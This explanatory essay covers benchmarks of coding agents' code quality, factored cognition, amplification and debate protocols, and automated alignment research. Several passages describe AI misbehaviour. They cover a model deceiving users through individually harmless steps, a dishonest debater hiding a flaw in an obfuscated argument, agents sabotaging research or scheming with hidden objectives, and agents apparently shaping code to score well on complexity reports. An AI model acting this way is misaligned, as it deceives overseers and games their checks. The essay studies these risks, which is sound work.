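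High scores on these measures do not always indicate bad architecture. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many AI developers use, scores 0.45 for verbosity because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This repetition lets a developer change one family without touching the others, which is close to what Parnas recommended. SciPy, a respected scientific library, has an erosion of 0.44. The measures can also miss a serious mistake. A payments service that stores bare numbers could have an erosion of 0, and might even score better than one with a money module because it contains less code.

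Models have improved since the paper's experiments, but their strict scores have hardly changed. The table shows results from the leaderboard on *SlopCode Bench*, published by Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark. Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons.

| Model and effort | All tests, including earlier ones | This checkpoint's tests only | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
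| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196. Its verbosity is 0.16, slightly below the human average, so the newest models do not have every weakness of the older ones. Erosion varies with the model and the effort setting, with no clear trend.

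### Prompts and feedback

The simplest remedy would be to ask for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and heavy nesting, and another that told the agent to plan before coding. The first prompt lowered average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, but the code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints with that prompt. Both prompts raised costs, by 12% on average, and lowered the strict scores. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list of bad habits and to 8.2% with planning.

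Specific feedback works better than general advice. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave agents reports on the complexity of their own code as they worked. On SlopCodeBench, the agents edited 87% to 94% of the functions that the reports flagged, and erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint.

This result is good enough to raise doubts about the measure. The human projects average 0.34, so agents that score 0.022 are probably writing code to score well in the reports rather than copying good programmers. The cutoff at 10 makes this easy. In the earlier example, a charging function with a CC of 10 and 64 lines adds nothing to erosion, but one more branch brings erosion to 88/124, or about 0.71. An agent can avoid that by splitting the function at any convenient line, whether or not the halves make sense as separate parts. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* suggests that the codebases in such benchmarks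 may be too small to show a benefit to correctness yet.

SlopCodeBench offers little sign of such a benefit either. Orlanski and colleagues measured how erosion at one checkpoint correlated with results at the next. The correlation with the pass rate was −0.018, which is practically nothing. The correlation with cost was 0.167, so more eroded code was slightly more expensive to extend. A plain count of lines predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. The cost of a checkpoint more than doubled over an average problem, but the programs also grew, and agents need more time to read a longer program however well it is organized.

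### The same task from two histories

Agents do worse at later checkpoints in SlopCodeBench, but the benchmark has no control group, so the cause could be harder requirements, mistakes in the earlier code, or poor structure in that code. Separating these explanations requires giving an agent the same task from two different starting points, as Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

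The experiment used 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. The task, model and tests were the same both times, and the agents never saw the tests. Five coding systems, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

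Agents passed the new task's tests 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than from the developers'. This loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% with the developers' code to 19.6% with the agents' own. Chance does not explain these losses, because at the first change, where both runs began from identical code, the own-code run did only 1.8 points better.

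Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. In 1,349 pairs it did not, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. More than a quarter of these failures arose because the agent had made no valid change for the previous task, so the next run began without a feature it should have had. In the other 647 pairs, the disadvantage disappeared. After the researchers removed a few tasks that earlier changes had already completed or that they could not evaluate, the agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

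Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly broken behavior rather than code that is harder to maintain. To look for maintenance problems directly, they compared six properties of each agent's change with the developers' version, including its size, its complexity and how much other code depended on it. None of the six predicted when an agent would fail when starting from its own code but succeed when starting from the developers'. Simpler changes were more likely to help with the next task, but this finding is exploratory and rests on 53 cases.

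However, the experiment is a weak test of architecture. Human developers had designed all 50 projects, and the typical change covered 17 lines in one file. By the third task, an agent had made at most two such changes to somebody else's design. The median project had only 1,744 lines of code, which a current model can read in full, so a bad division into parts would hinder it little. The 647 favorable pairs also came from easier tasks. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54% of them, compared with 24% of the rest. The comparison within each group is fair, but the favorable group leaves out many of the hard changes, where good structure would probably help most.

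### Whether kept tests would reveal the damage

Architecture is in principle separate from correctness. As long as the company sells only in euros, the version with bare numbers and the version with the money module pass the same tests, no matter how long those tests are kept. But most of the harm that researchers have measured so far is the kind that keeping earlier tests would reveal.

The two benchmarks' findings conflict less than they appear to. SlopCodeBench finds that structure decays when agents design a program themselves and extend it up to seven times. Pan and colleagues find no disadvantage from one or two small changes to a human design, provided the earlier tests still pass. Both findings can be true if structure decays slowly and causes problems only later, or if the decay is real but doesn't matter to agents, which don't get bored or lost in a 240-line function the way people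 do.

One case in the second study resembles the currency mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the DeepSeek model, had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The library's developers had defined two names once for the whole file, so that all its code could use them under either version of Python. The agent corrected only the lines that the task's tests exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and for the next one. Code that the developers added later relied on the shared names, and in the agent's version 8 of 10 tests then failed in code unrelated to the new task. This is also partly a semantic conflict, like the changes that passed alone and failed together, because the developers wrote the later code to work with their own definitions. An agent extending its own version would probably have noticed that the names did not exist. Still, both versions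 passed the tests at the time, although only the developers' version had the names that the later code needed.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives some support to the explanation based on broken behavior. It found that agents could often carry out an instruction when they started from a correct reference version of the program, but failed at the same instruction in code they had written themselves. According to its discussion, weaker and stronger agents have different weaknesses, and the strongest mainly need to avoid breaking earlier behavior as they edit. Rerunning the old tests would catch those failures.

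A better experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could let agents build SlopCodeBench programs for ten or twenty checkpoints, then have them add each new requirement twice, once to their own code and once to a well-organized version that passes the same tests. If agents did equally well with both, even in programs too large to read at once, a company could reasonably treat architecture as a matter of taste. If they did worse with their own code, the difference would measure what the tests had missed.

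For now, the payments company should rerun every earlier test after every change, because that addresses the largest loss measured so far. Pan and colleagues go further and tell practitioners that they do not need to review agents' code for style or structural drift to protect later maintenance. Two or three small changes are too little evidence for that advice.

### What maintainers reject

Experienced developers already judge qualities that tests do not measure when they read a change before accepting it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far these judgments differ from test results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source projects and tests decide whether each repair succeeded. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes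 industry test would get rejected*.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which METR estimated by having them review human-written changes too. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their changes after criticism, which human contributors normally can. METR therefore does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

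The study is evidence that passing tests is not enough, but it provides less evidence about architecture. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and changes that did not do what they were supposed to do among the maintainers' reasons. Better tests could catch the last two problems. Only the complaints about quality concern something that a test of behavior cannot measure, and on a small repair many of those complaints are probably about naming, repetition or house style.

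Maintainers also have different aims from the agents in the paired experiment. They expect to work on the code for years and want other people to be able to read it. An untidy function that causes the next agent no trouble may still be a good reason to reject a change if a person will have to debug it during an outage. This reason becomes weaker if agents eventually do all the repairs.

### Cheap rewriting

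Some developers argue that agents make architecture matter less, because agents can rewrite the whole program whenever its structure gets in the way. Carlini's C compiler, for example, cost much less than a team of engineers would have. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a blog post by a developer whose software has to last for decades, accepts this argument for programs that people use for a few days. If such a program needs a change six months later, it is usually easier to generate a new one. A reader of the post went further and asked why anyone should worry about source code when it is so easy to recreate.

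The post argues that architecture has become more important. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so it works better when clear boundaries in the code let it concentrate on the relevant part. The same boundaries let a person review a change without understanding the rest of it. Agents may need them less as models learn to handle more text, but people will need them just as much.

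A later post on the same site, *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, argues against rewriting because reviewers have read the old code, users have found faults in it, and it has handled real traffic, while nobody has such evidence about the new code. The post also cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that once a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its visible behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. A shop's program might rely on the payments service listing the newest payment first, although no ticket asked for that order. A rewritten service could change the order, pass every test, and still break the shop's program.

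Keeping the old tests answers part of this objection. If the company has added a regression test for every fault its users reported, a rewrite cannot bring those faults back unnoticed. But a rewrite also replaces code that worked, so every time the company starts over, it takes the risk that at least one of 200 new pieces contains an error its tests miss. Small changes to the existing code put far fewer pieces at risk.

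The post also mentions Joel Spolsky's essay on Netscape, which decided to rewrite its browser from scratch and then went nearly three years without a major new version. The comparison is somewhat weaker now, because agents might do the same work in weeks. In 1975, Brooks advised teams to plan to throw away their first version, because they would end up doing so anyway. Twenty years later he withdrew the advice as too simple and recommended growing a system in small steps and testing it with users along the way.

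Faster coding also doesn't settle how much care to take at the start. In the currency example, the money module took two hours to write and would save 24 if the company sold abroad, so it was worth writing if the chance of that was above 8%. If agents make all of that work ten times faster, the module takes 12 minutes and saves 2.4 hours. The company then loses less by making the wrong choice, but the threshold is still 8%.

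Some decisions stay hard to change however easy code becomes to write, because they involve things outside the code. Suppose the company sells in Japan for a month before anyone notices that its records have no currencies. An entry of 3,000 from that month could mean 30 euros or 3,000 yen. Rewriting the service would not recover the missing currency, so the company would have to ask the banks. It has also told 500 shops to read amounts in the old format. Adding a currency to that format could break the shops' programs, which the company's agents cannot rewrite because the company does not own them.

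## Factored cognition and the checking of decompositions

Somebody split the payments service project into 200 tickets before any agent wrote code. The company tests what each ticket produces, but no test checks the split. Researchers who wanted to supervise AI systems encountered this problem years before agents could write large programs. They asked whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into many small tasks, with each worker seeing little of the whole, and called the idea factored cognition. It is one of the most developed arguments for trusting a result because people can check its steps.

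### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

*Factored Cognition*, a page by the research organization Ought, begins with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but she cannot learn enough to answer a question about a field of physics she has never heard of. Ought then supposes that she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as she is and gets 15 minutes of its own time, but the copies work so fast that she sees their answers at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the iterated version, each copy has 100 assistants too, and so on.

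The amount of thinking grows quickly with each level of assistants. With one level, 25 hours of work lie behind the answer. With three levels, about a million people do 250,000 hours of work, though none of them thinks for longer than 15 minutes. One person working full-time would need more than a century to do that much. Ought asks which tasks would still be out of reach.

Paul Christiano turned the tree into a way of training AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building a training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier ones, which removes the need for a program that scores the final answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic operation, Amp(M), as a person answering a question with access to a model M. A simple version of the training works as follows.

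1. A model M₀ learns to answer small questions the way a person would.
2. A person answers harder questions by splitting them and putting the parts to M₀. Her answers are those of Amp(M₀).
3. A new model, M₁, learns to give the same answers without her help.
4. The person answers still harder questions with M₁, and the cycle repeats.

If the imitation is good, then after k rounds the model answers roughly as a tree of people k levels deep would, even though each person only worked with an assistant. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, models trained this way learned complex behaviors in algorithmic environments. Such tasks usually have definite right answers, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well the method works on fuzzy tasks, where competent judges may disagree.

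The method appealed to people who worry about oversight because it replaces a judgment nobody can make with many smaller ones that anyone can make. Ought contrasts outcome-based systems, where people supervise only the final result, with process-based systems, where they supervise each step of a task breakdown they understand. A person who cannot tell whether a long research report is right might still be able to tell whether each 15-minute contribution to it is right.

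The hope behind factored cognition depends on three premises: hard tasks can be split into small ones; a person can judge every step, including the steps that do the splitting; and steps that are each acceptable add up to an acceptable answer.

### The steps that split and recombine

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model split a question, answer the parts and combine the answers in separate stages. One of their questions is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model splits this into what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. It answers that a Great Dane stands at least 32 inches tall and a pouch is about 12 inches deep, and concludes that he could not fit.

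Anyone can check the height of a Great Dane in a reference book. Checking the split means asking whether correct answers to these three questions would settle the original one, and here they would. If the model had asked how much the dog weighs and how much a kangaroo can carry, even accurate answers would not have settled whether the dog fits. The parts also have to be easier than the original, or splitting achieves nothing. A series of essays on the forum LessWrong, also called *Factored Cognition*, leaves open what makes something a subproblem rather than a part of a large problem.

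Suppose a manager at the payments company splits the requirement that no customer pay twice into two tickets, one for the checkout page and one for the bank module. A reviewer can check either ticket by reading a few dozen lines of code. The split was supposed to make it easier to rule out double charges, but to check the split itself, he must still think of every way one could happen, such as a third part of the service repeating a request when the bank is slow.

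Recombination has a similar difficulty. If the person at the top of Ought's tree spends all 15 minutes reading her assistants' 100 answers, she has nine seconds for each and no time to think about how they fit together. She could ask ten assistants to summarize ten answers each. But one group may include "the bank treats a repeated request as a new charge" and another "the checkout repeats a request after five seconds". Each fact is unremarkable alone, so the summaries may leave both out, and then nobody will see them together.

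Formal proof is the exception, because Lean can also check the claim that two lemmas together imply a theorem. No one therefore had to review how the agents that repeated the Fermat proof divided the work.

Splits are at least rare in a wide tree. In the version with three levels of assistants, only 1% of the workers split and recombine, and the rest answer questions directly. A company could therefore spend a hundred times as much effort checking each split as checking each answer and only double its total bill. It should spend the most at the top, because a bad split there wastes the work of the whole tree, while one a level down wastes a hundredth of it. But extra effort helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. In the double-charge example, he has to know about parts of the service that neither ticket mentions.

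### Movie reviews, trivia and novels

Ought tested factored cognition with human participants. In its Relay Programming project, participants worked together on programming puzzles, and Ought built software that let users split questions recursively. Its technical report *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020) covers experiments with structured arguments for claims about movie reviews, in which each judge saw one step of an argument. This design directly tests whether people can check reasoning in pieces, but selective quotation can mislead them. If an argument says that a critic liked a film because he called the photography superb, a judge who sees only that step can confirm that the quotation is praise. She cannot know that the other ten paragraphs complain about the plot unless another step mentions them. Movie reviews are also short, so even a perfect score would leave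 open whether the approach works on a task that nobody could read in full.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of isolation when the workers are language models. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 got 86.0% right when it reasoned step by step in one conversation. It got 85.6% right when it wrote out subquestions and answers in one conversation, and 81.8% when it answered each subquestion in a separate conversation without seeing the original question. Splitting alone lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so most of the loss probably came from hiding the whole problem from the workers.

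Hiding the main question also helped by reducing the effect of misleading features in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. These features lowered accuracy by 11.3 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning but only 3.6 points with isolated subquestions. A worker who doesn't know the main question can't slant its answer toward a preferred conclusion. The model also changed its final answer more often when the researchers cut its written reasoning short or planted mistakes in it, so the answer depended more on that reasoning and checking the written steps was more informative. The model is several generations old, so the exact figures no longer describe current systems, but the tradeoff between accuracy and independence may well persist.

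OpenAI had applied the idea to longer texts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize small sections of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and they could work quickly because they did not have to read the books. Proponents of factored cognition had hoped for this kind of oversight, but the model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

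Current models can read a whole novel at once, so this method is no longer needed for books, but it still shows how a whole can go wrong even when people approve each part. A summary of chapter 3 may leave out a locked drawer because it seems trivial, and a person who compares the summary with the chapter would agree. If the drawer turns out to hold the murder weapon in chapter 30, no later step can restore the missing detail. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues do not establish how much of the shortfall came from losses like this and how much from the weakness of the 2021 model.

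### A million moves with the plan supplied

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), from the company Cognizant, shows how far a task can be split when the way to split it is already known. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Language models that had to write out the whole list of moves had succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. A model that gets each move right with 99.9% probability has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row.

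The group's system, MAKER, made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which became the input to the next call. To correct errors, MAKER asked the same question several times and stopped when one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and the worst case is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

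p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The probability of getting all s moves right is the probability that voting gets one move right, raised to the power s. If each vote is correct with probability 0.999 and the task has a million moves, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains practical for long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their run had no errors.

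The formula assumes that errors are independent. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), because a confused model tended to give such answers and to repeat its mistakes. The researchers found that discarding these answers did more to reduce shared errors than to raise average accuracy. Even with this filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

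MAKER can vote on every move separately only because the split is known in advance. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all 1,000 moves agreed. At 99% accuracy per move, almost every such answer would contain an error, and by the researchers' cost formula the run would be well over 10,000 times more expensive. The puzzle's structure makes the short steps possible. A move has one right answer under the given strategy, so identical answers are easy to count. The position of the disks contains everything needed for the next move. And if every move is correct, the whole solution is correct, so the per-step checks here also check the whole.

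Meyerson and colleagues say explicitly that they tested execution, not insight. They supplied the strategy in every prompt, and they acknowledge that a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle. In preliminary work, they also let agents split the problem, with other agents voting on which split to use, and got promising results on multiplying large numbers. That is a helpful next step, but a calculator can still test whether a proposed split gives the right total.

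Voting on a split would be riskier in the payments service. The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Otherwise, more voting makes the right answer less likely to win. Suppose 40% of an agent's attempts correctly propose a money module and 60% propose storing amounts as bare numbers. Voting selects the money module 23% of the time with k = 3 and about 2% of the time with k = 10, even though the larger k makes the result look more certain.

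### Which tasks split well

Most tasks come without a plan, so a team of agents has to divide the work itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, compares single agents with teams across 180 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organizing the agents and a benchmark. A later version has 260 configurations on six benchmarks. In some teams the agents worked independently. In others they talked to one another, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or did both. The researchers kept the tools and prompts the same and gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent.

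On financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could read regulatory filings while others looked into different sources, and they combined their findings at the end. On planning in Minecraft, a single agent succeeded on 56.8% of tasks, and every kind of team did worse, with success rates between 17.0% and 34.6%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials to the grid and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which only added messages, and a third agent did the crafting.

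Differences on the other benchmarks were smaller. Teams scored 2% to 15% below a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, while the best teams gained 9% on web browsing and 6% on office tasks. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent that already solved more than about 45% of a benchmark, because little room for improvement remained to offset the overhead of coordination.

Kim and colleagues describe the Minecraft tasks as sequential, with each action depending on the one before, and conclude that splitting hurts performance on such tasks. But the Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential, and splitting worked perfectly there. Two differences could explain this. MAKER used a division of labor designed for the puzzle, whereas the Minecraft teams divided the work in ways that made no sense for the task. MAKER could also make over three million calls, whereas each member of a Minecraft team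 had fewer steps than the single agent it was compared with. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how much a bad split hurts performance than of which tasks have no good split.

The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the extra text that agents produced when coordination failed, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. When they compared the share of failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance, so a company should test its own tasks before relying on the averages. For the payments service, the result supports giving closely linked tickets to one agent, as do the experiments on semantic conflicts.

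### Harmless steps with a hidden aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected in 2018 that even if every task split well, harmless steps can together carry out a computation whose aims no single step reveals.

A language model is an example. It produces each word by multiplying and adding billions of numbers. A large enough group of clerks could do those calculations with pocket calculators, and a second group could check them all. If the model had learned to deceive its users, every calculation would still be correct and harmless. The clerks could not discover the deception, because it depends on how the calculations connect and each clerk sees only one. Meyerson and colleagues also note, in discussing the limits of splitting, that any model's work already breaks down into primitive operations on a chip. They hope to divide tasks into larger steps that people can still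 express in language.

A supporter of amplification can point out that, unlike arithmetic, its steps are questions and answers in ordinary language, and a person can refuse one whose purpose she doesn't understand. But ordinary language can also conceal an aim. Suppose one ticket is to round every shop's payout down to a whole cent, another is to record the leftover fractions in a holding account, and a third is to transfer the holding account's balance each month to the account named in the settings. All three could appear in an honest payments service. If the named account belongs to an employee, a million payouts at an average of half a cent each would bring him 5,000 euros a day. A reviewer could catch him by reading all three tickets and looking up the account, but not by reading a single ticket.

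Meyerson and colleagues see splitting as a safety measure, because a worker with a narrow view is less able to plan harm or collude with others. This protects against workers with bad aims, but Yudkowsky's objection concerns aims that come from how the steps are arranged, which can arise even when every worker is honest. Protection against those has to come from whoever splits the task. If a trustworthy person splits it, she knows why each subtask exists. If an AI system splits it because there are too many subtasks for people to handle, somebody has to examine its splits together instead of one at a time.

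The objection shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. It is also hard to test, since an experiment would need a tree of steps large enough for something to be hidden in it, and a way to find what was hidden. Still, the possibility alone refutes the claim that checking each step guarantees a safe whole.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The remaining premise is that people can judge every step. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to reduce how many steps people have to judge. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides which one won. In the recursive form, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, the other chooses one to attack, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for a person to judge directly.

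*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large code change, and another claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes a line of the trace that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version in a minute without reading the code change.

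This works if the critic can find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and described what went wrong in a 2020 post, *Debate update*. According to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's audio edition, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem. They had no solution and thought it might be an important limitation for both debate and amplification.

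For example, suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these subclaims are true, and her opponent, Bob, knows from the test that one is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and then Alice divides that range into ten more. He would have to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row.

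A judge who looks at one subclaim at a time cannot tell the argument from a sound one, so the honest debater loses even though both sides know the argument is wrong. A quick test of the whole claim exposes the error, so checking the whole is easier here than checking the steps. Software teams face a milder version of this problem when every module passes its tests but the monthly accounts don't balance.

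### Estimates in place of refutations

One reply is to avoid splitting on demand. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol, requires the debater to write out the complete argument in advance, in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a coding AI would then need to document how and why every piece of its code works, which gives up most of the efficiency debate was supposed to bring.

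Their proposal, prover-estimator debate, still splits the claim into subclaims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. In the last round, a person judges the final subclaim directly.

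In the prime number example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. Together these estimates imply that Alice's overall claim is false. To earn a large reward, she must point to a range where he is badly wrong, but she can't locate the factor either. The range she picks probably has no factor, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After the next split it is off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, so training would teach her not to make such arguments.

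The protocol can also defeat a truthful argument. Suppose the number really is prime and Alice makes the same argument about ten ranges, this time truthfully. Bob can answer with the same estimates, and each will again be only slightly wrong. Alice would have to find another argument, such as one about the primality test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if she has a stable way to split her claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

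Suppose 99 studies have examined a drug and the claim is that a majority found it effective. If 66 did, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If those 17 are picked at random, each of the 66 studies has a 26% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 found the drug effective, a single mistake overturns the claim. Picking that one at random gives each of the 50 only a 2% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 50. For an argument in which all n steps must hold, ρ is n.

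If Alice has no stable split, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is true, so some correct answers would lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both depend on unstable splits. The estimates also take a lot of computation. The guaranteed bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, and for the 100 assistants in Ought's thought experiment it has 91 digits. The bound may be far from what training would need, but the guarantee currently covers only splits into a few parts.

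The proof also needed repair because an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

### When every step has to hold

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol in October. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her split is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument and without needing to know which subclaim is false. The debate then continues on the subclaim he picked.

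In the drug example, if Alice lies about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 studies she counts as favorable are not. Each study Bob picks at random has a 26% chance of exposing her, so 16 picks would have about a 99% chance. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. The older protocol guaranteed good results only on average, with Bob's strategy adjusted to Alice's.

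The researchers also proved that no protocol can check such an argument with far fewer questions than theirs if a person's judgment is a black box, meaning that others can ask it questions but cannot inspect how it works. The number needed is about ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of splitting. Suppose the claim is that all 200 tickets in the payments service are correct. One wrong ticket makes the claim false, so ρ is 200, and someone who wants to be right 99% of the time must check at least 196 tickets. The trust premise and mathematical proofs have the same all-or-nothing form, so debate cannot save the reviewers any work on either unless they find a way around the black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

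These guarantees are theorems about idealized debaters. Li and colleagues mention earlier experiments where simpler forms of debate helped weaker language models judge the work of other models, but no published experiment appears to have trained models under the prover-estimator rules. It is also unclear how many real claims have stable splits. A claim about a majority of studies is a convenient case, but people who argue about whether a research project succeeded seldom agree on a formula for turning the evidence into a verdict.

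The theory also assumes that somebody can check the split. Li and colleagues require a rule that computes the answer to the original question from the answers to the parts, and a person must be able to verify easily that the rule is right. Debaters who propose a valid split that is hard to verify lose. This assumption is reasonable because a protocol needs some starting point. But the manager's split of the double-charge requirement into two tickets would have passed such a check if her reviewer had not thought of the slow bank, and every later step of the debate would have relied on it.

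## Combining sound results into a conclusion

A research project usually ends in a judgment. Doctors read ten studies of a drug and decide whether to prescribe it, and an AI company reads a hundred tests of a new model and decides whether to release it. Nobody can check such a judgment by running it, as the payments company can with its service, or derive it from the studies by fixed rules, as a theorem is derived from its lemmas. Somebody has to decide how strongly the results together support the conclusion, and they can get that wrong even if every study is sound.

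Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this argument to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their paper reports no experiments. It examines several researchers' proposal to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research.

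### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues model the plan as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to make Agent N+1 safe. Their work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developers release Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

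The plan could fail because Agent N sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make Agent N+1 safe, though in the second case the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They are concerned with an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong, even though no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

1. Developers cannot directly measure what they care about, because they cannot safely release a powerful agent just to see whether it does serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real agent.
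2. That judgment is a fuzzy task, and one on which people make systematic mistakes.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will pick up the mistakes that reviewers fail to notice, so some studies will contain errors that survive review. Bowkis and colleagues call this output-level failure.
4. Even if every study is right about its result and about its own uncertainty, the uncertainties of different studies are connected. An assessor who misjudges the connections will reach a wrong overall estimate. This is aggregation-level failure.
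5. In most fields, later work would expose the mistake. Here the developers may already have released a dangerous agent.

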